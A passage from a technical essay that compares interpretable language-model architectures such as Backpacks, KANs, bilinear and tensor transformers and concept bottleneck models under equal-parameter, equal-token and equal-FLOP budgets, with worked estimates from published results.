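| Total parameters | 124 million | 170 million | 1.37 |
| Total parameters without embeddings | 85 million | 131 million | 1.54 |
| FLOPs per token | 257 million | 355 million | 1.38 |
| Stored numbers, senses in a lookup table | 124 million | 743 million | 5.99 |
| FLOPs per token, senses in a lookup table | 257 million | 266 million | 1.04 |

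"Matches the loss" and "needs 37% more parameters" therefore describe the same result. The first describes the near-zero difference in loss when the transformer cores are equal, and the second describes the difference in size when the losses are equal. Hewitt and colleagues warn that their models are not parameter-comparable and call the extra parameters a tax for the interface that sense vectors provide. Matching the core is a sensible way to test whether a model loses anything when its output must pass through a sum of fixed vectors, but it can't show whether the extra 46 million parameters would have been more useful elsewhere.

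Those parameters would be enough for six and a half more layers in the baseline. Nobody trained that model, but Hewitt and colleagues trained baselines of about 30, 70 and 124 million parameters, with losses of 3.54, 3.20 and 3.01 nats. Extending the trend to 170 million gives a loss of about 2.91, or a perplexity a little above 18. At equal total parameters, the Backpack's penalty is therefore roughly 0.1 nats, or 3% of the loss. Both architectures use 2.1 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so the deeper transformer would also almost match the Backpack's compute, at about 354 million FLOPs per token. Hewitt and colleagues also timed the models on an A100, a standard data-centre chip, and found that Backpacks took about 1.4 times as long to run as their underlying transformers, which is close to the ratios of their parameters and FLOPs.

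This agreement holds only during training. Sense vectors don't depend on context, so a trained Backpack can compute them all once and look them up afterwards, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. The table would hold 16 × 50,257 × 768 numbers, or about 618 million. The model would then store six times as many numbers as the baseline but need only 4% more FLOPs per token, and its predictions would not change. Someone who compared only the parameter counts would think the two versions were very different models.

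### The Backpack result at other sizes

At the two smaller sizes, the Backpacks had a lower loss than transformers the size of their cores. The difference was about 0.088 nats with a core of 30 million parameters, 0.042 with 70 million and 0.005 with 124 million. The sense vectors added between 33% and 43% to the total parameter count at every size, so the extra parameters reduced the loss by less as the models grew. If the trend continued, a larger Backpack would have a higher loss than a transformer the size of its own core, and "matches the loss" would be false however the parameters were counted. Three sizes with one run each are weak evidence for that. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't train anything larger and say it is uncertain whether larger Backpacks will perform as well as transformers. The follow-up work that Gao and colleagues describe is on model editing and Chinese rather than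 larger models. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) uses the same weighted sum of sense vectors.

Models with equal average loss also differed on individual tests. The largest Backpack did better than its baseline on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict the last word of a passage (37.5% against 34.9%). It did worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). The gap on BLiMP grew from 2.2 points at the smallest size to 5.6 at the largest, because the transformers improved and the Backpacks hardly did. Gao and colleagues suggest that adding up fixed vectors may limit a model where the meanings of words interact in nonlinear ways. Hewitt and colleagues respond to a similar worry about negation by saying that the transformer core can recognise a negation and put more weight on other senses. The BLiMP scores give the worry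 some support, but they don't show that adding up vectors causes the gap.

In another experiment, the team held a core of 72.7 million parameters fixed, trained for half as long, and varied the number of senses. Perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per token, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16, and 24.1 with 64. Going from one sense to four added 1.3 million parameters and lowered the loss by 0.28 nats, while going from 16 to 64 added 19.7 million and lowered it by only 0.08. All four models are the same size if only core parameters are counted, yet the best and worst differ by nearly half a nat. The effect of adding parameters can depend heavily on where in the network they are added, which is a reason to be careful with any rule that treats parameters as interchangeable.

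### Curves in place of weights

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection, or edge, and its neurons only add their inputs. An MLP instead has a single weight on each connection and the same fixed nonlinear function at every neuron. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed KANs as a more accurate and more interpretable alternative to MLPs, at least on small scientific problems. They also suggested replacing the MLPs in transformers with KANs.

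The name comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It holds that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. The one-variable functions in the theorem can be so jagged that no network could learn them, and for that reason earlier researchers had largely dismissed it as a basis for machine learning. Liu and colleagues kept the idea but allowed any number of layers of any width, betting that most functions in science have a smooth version of this form.

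Each curve is a spline, a smooth line pieced together from short polynomials. The input range is divided into G intervals, and the spline is a sum of G + K bumps called basis functions, where K is the degree of the polynomials, usually 3. Training adjusts the height of each bump. The full curve on an edge is

φ(x) = w_b × x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s × Σ c_i B_i(x)

in which the first term is an ordinary fixed activation function, the B_i are the bumps and the c_i their heights.

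A person can plot and inspect every curve in a KAN. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five neurons in its middle layer on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). An automatic procedure removed four of those neurons and left three curves, recognisable as a sine, a square and an exponential. After a user named the three functions and trained the few remaining constants, the network returned the original formula. Using the same approach, they found that a KAN multiplies two numbers through the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

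### The first claims of parameter efficiency

Liu and colleagues wrote that a fair comparison of two families of models covers both their accuracy and their number of parameters. On a Poisson equation, a standard differential equation in physics, their KAN with about 100 parameters had an error of 10⁻⁷, while an MLP with about 10,000 parameters had an error of 10⁻⁵. KANs also fitted all 15 of the special functions they tested from mathematics and physics better than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On a set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, however, the two did about equally well on average.

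The largest ratio came from knot theory. Researchers at DeepMind trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict a knot property called the signature, with 78.0% accuracy. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. Soon after the KAN preprint appeared, a laboratory at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80%, and Liu and colleagues added this result to a later version. The factor of 1,500 mostly reflected how oversized DeepMind's network was for the problem. DeepMind had no reason to make the network small, so it was a poor baseline for a claim about size.

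Even the figure of 200 depends on what counts as a parameter. The KAN has 31 edges with six spline coefficients each, for a total of 186. A later study also counted the two scaling factors on each edge and other learned numbers, and got 294 for the same network.

Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs were usually ten times slower to train than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They explained that chips are fast when they apply one function to a lot of data, but a KAN has a different function on every edge. They said they hadn't tried hard to speed up their code and saw the slowness as an engineering problem. They also said the Poisson test might be unfair to MLPs, since its solution is a formula and KANs are good at formulas.

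### KANs and MLPs on equal budgets

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, once at equal parameters and once at equal FLOPs. They began by deriving both counts for a single layer. An MLP has one weight per edge and a KAN has G + K + 3 learned numbers. An MLP layer spends 2 FLOPs per edge, while a KAN layer spends

9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3

With G = 3 and K = 3, a KAN layer has 9 parameters and uses 204 FLOPs per edge, which is 9 times the parameters and 102 times the FLOPs of an MLP layer of the same shape. It therefore uses about 11 times as many FLOPs per parameter, and this factor ranges from 7 to 23 across all the settings that Yu and colleagues tried. The factor of 11 is close to the tenfold slowdown that Liu and colleagues measured, but the agreement may be partly luck because networks this small rarely use a chip's full capacity.

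Matching FLOPs pairs a KAN with a much larger MLP than matching parameters does. A KAN with one hidden layer of 16 neurons has as many parameters as an MLP with 144 hidden neurons, and as many FLOPs as an MLP with 1,632. Yu and colleagues trained MLPs with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons and, on most tasks, KANs with hidden layers of 2 to 16. They then compared the best KAN result with the best MLP result at each parameter or FLOP budget.

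| Task | Datasets | Better at equal parameters | Better at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP on 6, KAN on 1, level on 1 | Same |
| Images | 8 | MLP on all | MLP on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP on both | MLP on both |
| News topics (AG News) | 1 | MLP | MLP |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 1 | KAN, slightly | MLP, slightly |
| Symbolic formulas | 8 | KAN on 7 | KAN on 2, MLP on 1, level on 5 |

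On images and audio, the KAN lost whether parameters or FLOPs were matched. On CoLA and the formulas, the result depended on which was matched. The paper's summary says that KANs win only on symbolic formulas "under the same number of parameters or FLOPs". Its results clearly support this for parameters, but at equal FLOPs the two architectures are nearly tied on the formulas. Liu and colleagues found a real advantage for KANs under the budget they chose, and most of it came from the extra arithmetic KANs do per parameter.

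Yu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with LBFGS, the optimiser Liu and colleagues had used, and the pattern stayed much the same. However, Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for both kinds of network and could favour whichever has the noisier scores.

Their FLOP count also depends on the algorithm used to evaluate the splines. At any input, only K + 1 of a spline's bumps are above zero. With K = 3, that is four of six bumps when G = 3 and four of 203 when G = 200, a setting that Liu and colleagues used. Most of a fine-grained KAN's parameters therefore have no effect on the output for a given input, like the unused rows of an embedding table. The official code evaluates all the bumps anyway, so the formula's count rises from 204 FLOPs per edge at G = 3 to 697 at G = 20. Code that evaluated only the four active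 bumps would avoid most of that increase, and the equal-FLOP results would shift in the KAN's favour at fine grids.

To find out where the KAN's advantage came from, Yu and colleagues gave MLPs learned spline activations. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula task. They also matched the KANs on two general datasets where plain MLPs had trailed, but on images the splines added parameters and computation with little other effect. Performance did not differ significantly between networks with a spline for every edge and networks with only one for each input or output. This matters for interpretability because a person can read a KAN as a formula only if each edge has its own curve. The accuracy seems to come from the splines, and a layer could use far fewer of them, while the readable layout accounts for much of the parameter count.

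### What later work changed

Later research has narrowed the claims on both sides. Gao and colleagues cite a critical assessment by Hou and colleagues (2025), which found that KANs often require heavy computation and are unstable to train, and that they do worse than MLPs as models or inputs grow. But *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared KANs and MLPs on 12 classification datasets and found KANs more accurate on nine. Those nine wins can't overturn the results of Yu and colleagues unless the networks had comparable budgets.

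*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that its best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than its best KAN, while the KAN was much smaller and trained significantly faster. A KAN that is slow for its size can still train faster than an MLP if it is small enough. The study called a direct comparison of the two unfair and trained smaller MLPs with about as many parameters as the KAN. The best of these kept all 11 hidden layers, so matching parameter counts also requires choosing which dimension of the baseline to shrink.

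*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) is the most careful of the later comparisons. Its networks search for the lowest energy of skyrmions, which are stable twisted patterns in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an MLP with default settings. When the MLP had a better activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and which network was ahead depended on whether they were compared at equal numbers of training passes or at equal time. KANs used parameters more efficiently between about 400 and 10,000 parameters. They also tended to succeed more often at equal numbers of passes, but not at equal time.

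That study attributes reported speed gaps at least as much to the code that runs the networks as to the architectures. Faster implementations have therefore weakened the original tenfold gap as a general claim about KANs. They don't affect the parameter-matched results, because they don't change the number of parameters.

None of these KANs was a language model, and in Yu and colleagues' text tasks, small networks only classified sentences and articles. As a rough estimate from the formulas, replacing every MLP in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small with KAN layers of the same width, at G = 3 and K = 3, would raise its parameters from 124 million to about 577 million, or 4.7 times as many, and multiply its FLOPs per token by about 46. A designer would presumably use narrower layers, but a version narrow enough to match the original's parameters would still use many times as many FLOPs.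 Liu and colleagues left open whether language has the kind of smooth structure that would let a narrow KAN succeed.

### When to match parameters

Matching parameter counts is the right rule when memory is the limit. Someone who wants to run a model on a phone or a single graphics card needs the architecture that predicts best in the available memory, and may accept more arithmetic to get it. The count has to describe the model as it will be stored. At two bytes per number, a Backpack that computes its senses takes up 0.34 gigabytes, which suits a device with little memory. One that looks them up takes 1.49 gigabytes but is better for a device with a slow processor. Besides the weights, memory has to hold the sense vectors for the text being processed. These come to 6.3 million numbers for one text of 512 tokens, and for a batch of 32 such texts they outnumber the model's parameters.

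Parameter counts are also informative when data is scarce, because a model with too many parameters can fit its examples without learning the pattern behind them. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on 1,000 examples and kept refining its splines. Its test error fell until the splines had about 50 intervals (about 750 parameters in that network), then rose again. They conjecture that test error is lowest when the numbers of parameters and examples are about equal. This argument is weaker for language models, which train on far more tokens than they have parameters.

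Matching parameter counts is misleading when a paper uses it to support a claim about training compute or overall efficiency and the two architectures do different amounts of arithmetic per parameter. It makes KANs look more efficient than they are, because they do a lot of arithmetic per parameter, and it would penalize a Backpack with a lookup table as much as a transformer six times its size. Reporting FLOPs per parameter next to the count would let readers correct for this.

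It isn't clear that the small KANs in scientific work saved meaningful resources by using fewer parameters. The MLP in the Poisson test has 10,000 parameters, which take up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. The benefit of the smaller network is that a person can look at all of its curves, and the relevant comparison for that purpose is the number of edges. The knot network has 31 edges, however many parameters each contains.

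## Equal training tokens

Token-matched comparisons usually give both architectures the same text in the same order. Many papers match training steps instead. A step is one update of the weights from one batch of text, so equal steps mean equal tokens if the batch size and context length are also equal. Both methods measure how much a model learns per example, without accounting for how much computation each example takes.

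Comparing models at equal training tokens is easy to run and to read. Researchers can plot two loss curves against tokens on one chart, and the result doesn't depend on the chip or the software. Training both models on the same text also removes one source of chance differences between them.

Comparing models at equal training tokens favours larger models because it ignores how much compute each token takes. For a fixed number of tokens, the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss falls as parameters are added. Doubling a model of 500 million parameters lowers its predicted loss by about 0.095 nats, so an interpretable architecture with a penalty of that size could still match a baseline half as large. A token-matched result is hard to interpret without knowing each model's parameter count or FLOPs per token.

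### When data is scarcer than compute

Comparing models at equal training tokens is the right test when a developer can get more computation but not more text. For example, a hospital may have a fixed archive of records, and some languages have little written text. In these cases, an architecture that learns more from each example is worth having even if each example takes longer to process.

The token count includes repeats, however, and a developer who is short of text can train on it several times. A fair test for that developer would fix the text and let each architecture train on it repeatedly until its loss on held-out text stops improving. One design may keep improving for ten passes while another starts to memorise its examples after three. Studies that fix both the text and the number of passes only approximate this test.

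The Chinchilla formula also shows how much extra text a penalty could require. Suppose an interpretable model ends training with a loss δ nats above its baseline's, and its developers want to close the gap with text alone, without enlarging the model. More tokens reduce only the data term of the loss, B/D^β, so the developers must reduce that term by δ. The number of tokens must grow by a factor of

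(data term / (data term − δ))^(1/β)

For Chinchilla, the data term is 0.142 nats and β is 0.2849. Closing a penalty of 0.05 nats would therefore take about 4.6 times as many tokens. No amount of additional training data would close a penalty larger than 0.142 nats.

### Bilinear layers and SwiGLU

Bilinear layers are a good case for token matching because they have the same number of parameters as the layers they replace and do almost the same arithmetic. Many current language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which is

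SwiGLU(x) = D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

where x is the layer's input, D, L and R are weight matrices (not tokens or loss, as elsewhere), and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. The function swish(z) is z × sigmoid(z), and the sigmoid is always between 0 and 1. A bilinear layer leaves out the swish:

Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

A neuron in the bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (l · x)(r · x), where l and r are its rows of L and R. Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, where the pair x_i and x_j has weight l_i × r_j. These weights are fixed after training, so a researcher can calculate how strongly any two inputs interact without running the model. The same neuron in SwiGLU has an extra factor, sigmoid(l · x), which changes with the whole input, so the weights alone don't determine the strength of each interaction.

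Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this property into a method. They choose an output direction of interest and add up the pair weights of all the neurons that contribute to it, which gives a single symmetric matrix. Any such matrix has a set of eigenvectors v_i at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue λ_i, and the output in the chosen direction is exactly

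Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value matter most, and if a few of them dominate, a person has only a few patterns to inspect.

A layer that computes x₁ × x₂ is a simple example. Its matrix has two eigenvectors, one along x₁ + x₂ and one along x₁ − x₂, and the product equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only one input is active, the two terms cancel. If both are active, the first term is larger and the output is positive, so the layer acts as an AND gate.

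Pearce and colleagues found a circuit in a six-layer language model that combines negation words such as "not" with features that promote negative words such as "bad", and raises the probability of positive words. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. The output computed from their eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation.

The team chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also tested features more widely in models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. The weights show how the layer builds a feature, but in deep models the method still needs a sparse autoencoder to supply the output directions, and training one requires running text through the model. The results also depend on how long the autoencoder trains. In one test, training it 16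 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

### The cost of removing the swish

To measure the penalty, Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories. They compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU and with ReGLU, which uses a different nonlinear function on the gate. They made the comparison once with equal numbers of epochs (passes through the data) and once with equal training time.

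| Held equal | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The bilinear model's loss was 0.016 nats (1.2%) higher than SwiGLU's after the same number of epochs. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. The difference almost disappeared when the models trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers are less data-efficient but "equally compute efficient", and have little disadvantage when data is abundant.

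"Compute" here means time on the team's own machines, not FLOPs. At the study's widths, the three matrices take about 6.3 million FLOPs per token in each layer of either model. The swish applies to only 2,048 numbers, so even at ten operations each it would add about 0.3%. If the bilinear model needs 6% more tokens, it therefore also needs about 6% more FLOPs. Since the two models tied at equal training time, each SwiGLU step took about 6% longer, probably because the software handled the swish as a separate operation that moved numbers in and out of memory. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change the result.

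The 6% figure may also be too low. With the exponent of 0.060 used earlier, a 1.2% loss gap corresponds to about 22% more compute. That exponent comes from larger models trained on different text, so an exact match would be surprising. But the learning rate fell steadily during training in the paper's TinyStories setup, and loss tends to drop quickly near the end of such a run. If the team read the 6% from the last part of SwiGLU's loss curve, a separate SwiGLU run with its own complete schedule could probably have reached the same loss with fewer tokens. The paper doesn't state how the team obtained the figure.

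Other evidence also suggests a small penalty. Pearce and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did better than ordinary MLPs and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Their own result held at every size they tried.

Pearce and colleagues also tried to convert an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and had trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its swish activation has the form z × sigmoid(βz), which becomes z/2 when β is zero, so gradually lowering β to zero makes the layer bilinear. They lowered β over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. As a control, they trained an unmodified copy on the same number of tokens, because the new text differed from TinyLlama's original data and that alone could affect the loss. The converted model finished about 0.05 nats behind the control, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took about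 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. The team tried only one schedule, so the smallest achievable gap is unknown.

### A transformer built from polynomials

Bilinear MLPs leave attention unchanged, including its nonlinear softmax step. Each attention head takes the dot products of a token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can attend to. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Because softmax isn't a polynomial, the kind of weight analysis that works for a bilinear layer can't describe the whole model.

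Logan Riggs, an interpretability researcher, tested a replacement in January 2026. In his bilinear attention, each head has two sets of queries and keys. It computes two sets of scores, multiplies them element by element, and uses the products as weights without a softmax. Combined with bilinear MLPs, this gives a tensor transformer, in which almost every step is a polynomial that researchers can analyse with linear algebra. (Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, which breaks the pattern in a small part of the model.)

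He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. There was one model for each combination of MLP (bilinear or SwiGLU) and attention (bilinear or softmax). He counted how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0, so the comparison matched the models on loss and measured the tokens they used. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention required slightly more batches, and the tensor transformer needed about 4% more.

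The models with bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters. One model that Riggs released has 18 layers and a width of 1,152. At that size, a second set of query and key matrices adds about 48 million weights, which accounts for the 10%. Every token uses those weights, so they also add roughly 10% to the FLOPs per token. Multiplying 1.04 by 1.10 gives about 14% more training compute to reach the same loss, before counting the second set of attention scores.

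Equal parameters would also increase the number of extra tokens the tensor transformer needs. By the Chinchilla constants, 10% more parameters would lower the baseline's loss by about 0.014 nats, enough for it to reach a loss of 3.0 with about 6% fewer tokens. The tensor transformer would then need about 10% more tokens than the baseline instead of 4%. This is a rough estimate, since the constants come from other data and training methods. By the same constants, a 4% difference in tokens corresponds to about 0.01 nats. With one run of each design, chance could account for some of a gap that small.

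Riggs saw much worse results for the tensor designs in earlier experiments with models around the size of GPT-2 small. This could mean that the designs improve with scale, but he thinks a more likely reason is that the codebase's settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. As a fairer baseline, he also tried differential attention, a published design that also has extra queries and keys. Its developers reported that it needs about 36% fewer tokens than ordinary attention, but in his setup it did about 100% worse. He suggests that scale, settings or a bug could be the cause. Since the codebase gave such a poor result for a design with good published results, its comparisons may also be unfair to bilinear attention.

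Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Elsewhere he describes tensor transformers as, conservatively, 90% as efficient as ordinary ones. The compute estimate of 14% is near the pessimistic end of his range. The optimistic end depends on improvements he didn't test, including better forms of polynomial attention and faster processing of long texts. The interpretability benefit isn't established yet either, since Riggs reports that he still can't interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

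### The assumption of equal time per step

Riggs wanted to compare training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. In his runs, softmax attention was much faster per step because it used a kernel, a program written specifically for the chip, and bilinear attention had none. He didn't want to write one, so he assumed that both kinds of attention took the same time per step, which makes the ratio of training times equal to the ratio of steps. The 4% is therefore a result about tokens, and his measured times would have favoured softmax by much more.

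He partly justified the assumption by showing that bilinear attention can need fewer operations than softmax attention on long texts. Let n be the number of tokens in the text and d_h the number of entries in each query, key and value vector. Softmax attention computes n² scores, each from a dot product of length d_h, then uses the n² weights to combine the value vectors. Each stage takes n²d_h multiplications, for a total of 2n²d_h.

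Calculated directly, bilinear attention takes 3n²d_h, because it has two sets of scores. But the product of two dot products is itself a dot product between longer vectors:

(q₁ · k₁)(q₂ · k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂) · (k₁ ⊗ k₂)

Here q₁ ⊗ q₂ is the list of all d_h² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. With these longer queries and keys, the output is the matrix product queries × keys × values. Multiplying the keys by the values first gives the same result and avoids computing the n² scores. This step takes n × d_h² × d_h multiplications, and applying the queries takes the same number, for a total of 2n × d_h³. Softmax doesn't allow this shortcut because each weight depends on all the scores in its row.

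Bilinear attention therefore takes fewer operations when 2n × d_h³ < 2n² × d_h, which simplifies to

n > d_h²

For d_h = 128, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. Riggs calculates this correctly but writes 1,600 in his conclusion, apparently a slip of a factor of ten. Many models train on texts between those two lengths, so the difference matters. The reordered calculation takes four times as many multiplications as softmax attention at 4,096 tokens, but about 61 times fewer at a million tokens.

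The threshold is probably higher in practice. A language model lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so good software can skip about half of the n² scores in softmax attention. The reordered calculation handles this restriction by keeping a running total of keys and values, which does not reduce its computation. The threshold then doubles to 32,768 tokens.

The shortcut also comes with a limit on expressiveness. Riggs notes that the rank of a bilinear head's table of attention weights can't exceed d_h². Every row of the table is therefore a mixture of at most d_h² basic patterns, while softmax attention can have as many patterns as there are tokens. This limit matters only when the text is longer than d_h² tokens, which is also where the shortcut starts to save operations. Evidence from shorter texts therefore can't show whether bilinear attention would still need only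 4% more tokens at the lengths where it would be faster.

### Equal steps with unequal models

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trained five small language models for the same number of steps, but the models differed from one another much more than those of Riggs or of Pearce and colleagues. The paper proposes a general theory of interpretable machine learning, and the experiment tests a few designs that the theory describes. All five models use the same four-layer transformer with a width of 128, and each trained for 5,000 steps on a corpus based on TinyStories. Each batch contained 64 texts of 256 tokens, so each model trained on about 82 million tokens.

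One of the five models is an ordinary language model, and the other four predict tokens through 623 labelled concepts. A pure concept bottleneck model uses only the concepts. The other three add a residual, a second channel for information that the concepts miss. The first leaves the residual unconstrained, and the second follows Steerling. In the third, the team's own design, the concept part trains on its own loss and the residual's training doesn't affect it. Switching off the residual therefore leaves the same concept model that training it alone would have produced.

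| Model | Parameters | Relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.21 million | 1.00 |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | 1.17 |
| Concepts with isolated residual | 6.02 million | 1.43 |
| Steerling-like | 6.07 million | 1.44 |
| Concepts with unconstrained residual | 9.78 million | 2.32 |

These counts include buffers, which are stored numbers that training doesn't change. By the usual formula, a transformer of this shape has about 0.8 million weights in its layers, and an embedding table and head for the 2,000-token vocabulary add about 0.5 million, so most of the ordinary model's 4.21 million seem to be buffers. If the other models have the same buffers, the models differ proportionally more in trained weights than in the table's counts.

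Barbiero and colleagues report the models' perplexities in a bar chart and in words, without exact losses. The concepts-only model's perplexity was more than ten times the ordinary model's, so its loss was more than 2.3 nats higher. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the unconstrained and Steerling-like designs came within what the paper calls "a small factor" of the ordinary model. That can still be a large gap in loss, since a factor of 1.5 in perplexity is 0.41 nats, more than four times the predicted gain from doubling a 500-million-parameter model.

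The result for the concepts-only model is convincing because that model had more parameters than the ordinary one and still did far worse. More training text probably wouldn't close the gap. The 623 concepts are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the next token than the input does, and a predictor that sees only the concepts can't recover anything useful they leave out. Madsen and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they removed the residual from their concept module. Validation loss was higher from the start of training and stayed higher throughout, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Their module also had unlabelled concepts, which may be why the effect was smaller.

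The experiment can't show how much the residual designs hurt performance. They had at least 43% more stored parameters than the ordinary model, so comparing the models after equal training steps favoured them, and the loss in performance at equal size would probably be larger. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the different residuals, because the unconstrained design has over 60% more parameters than the other two.

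The interpretable models also received more information from the same text. All the models trained to predict the next token, but the interpretable ones also trained on concept labels that an automatic pipeline had added to the text. The labels might be useful to someone with little text, but a count of 82 million tokens leaves out the information in them and the computation needed to produce them.

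## Equal training FLOPs

A FLOP-matched comparison trains both architectures with the same total number of FLOPs. A design that uses more FLOPs per token must therefore train on fewer tokens or use a smaller model. This keeps it from looking better simply because it is larger, which can happen when researchers match only the number of training tokens.

### Why compute became the standard budget

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the practical reason for fixing compute. A developer usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and can train its largest model only once. The chips and time fix the compute C, but the developer can still choose the model size N and the number of tokens D.

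Developers hadn't always treated size and data as a trade-off. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a 2022 study of mixture-of-experts architectures also used a fixed number of training tokens, and may therefore have underestimated how much the experts help.

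FLOPs are also easy to compare between laboratories, since two teams with different chips get the same figure if they count the same operations.

Matching FLOPs does not determine how each architecture should divide its budget between model size and training tokens. A study can train both designs at one size and adjust only the number of tokens, or it can compare each design at its own best size, as an IsoFLOP sweep does.

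### An IsoFLOP sweep, step by step

Researchers choose several compute budgets and train several model sizes at each one. A model with N parameters gets D = C/(6N) training tokens, where C is the budget in FLOPs. The table shows five sizes at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, with losses predicted from the Chinchilla constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 83 billion | 2.632 |
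| 400 million | 42 billion | 2.572 |
| 800 million | 21 billion | 2.553 |
| 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 2.575 |
| 3.2 billion | 5 billion | 2.636 |

The next step is to train every model to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, usually falls towards the end of a run, so a loss taken from the middle of a longer run is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues think that using such mid-run losses helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to recommend models that were too large.

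The researchers then fit a parabola to the losses at each budget, with the logarithm of N on the horizontal axis. Its lowest point estimates the best size and the lowest loss. For the table, the estimated best size is about 785 million parameters, while the exact optimum of the formula is 774 million. The researchers can then plot the lowest loss at each budget against compute. This gives one curve per architecture, and the compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two architectures' curves at a given loss.

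The table also shows why a comparison at a single size can mislead. Halving or doubling the best size raises the loss by only about 0.02 nats, but using a quarter of the best size raises it by 0.08 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to losing 43% of the compute, or a multiplier of 1.8. A study that trained both designs at a size that suited only the dense baseline could report such a penalty for an interpretable architecture that had none at its own best size.

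The parabola is an approximation, since the true curve isn't symmetric unless the exponents α and β are equal. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, calculated the resulting error on simulated data without noise. With exponents close to Chinchilla's, the estimated best size is off by 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times it. The error can be larger in real sweeps, especially when the sizes aren't centred on the optimum. Czech and colleagues also used the published data for Meta's Llama 3 to extrapolate to the budget of the largest model, and the parabola method gave an estimate of the best number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did.

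That error of 60% in the number of tokens would waste only about 6.5% of the compute, because loss changes little near the optimum. A sweep therefore estimates the lowest loss more reliably than it estimates the best size. In the table's example, the parabola's lowest loss is right to within 0.001 nats. This helps comparisons of architectures, which depend mainly on the lowest losses.

### One set of models at equal tokens and at equal FLOPs

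Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, report both kinds of comparison for the same designs. None of the designs is meant to be interpretable, but the study shows how much the choice of budget can matter by itself. It compares an ordinary transformer, a transformer in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens, Mamba, and two hybrids of attention and Mamba. Mamba keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. One hybrid mixes whole layers of attention and Mamba, and the other also combines the two inside some layers.

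All the models have about 0.97 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and a context of 8,000 tokens. The team trained each on 60 billion tokens, then trained the designs that use fewer FLOPs per token on more text until their total FLOPs matched the transformer's.

| Model | Loss at 60 billion tokens | FLOPs used | Loss at 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.750 | 60 billion |
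| Mostly local attention | 2.741 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.724 | 71 billion |
| Mamba | 2.758 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.736 | 73 billion |
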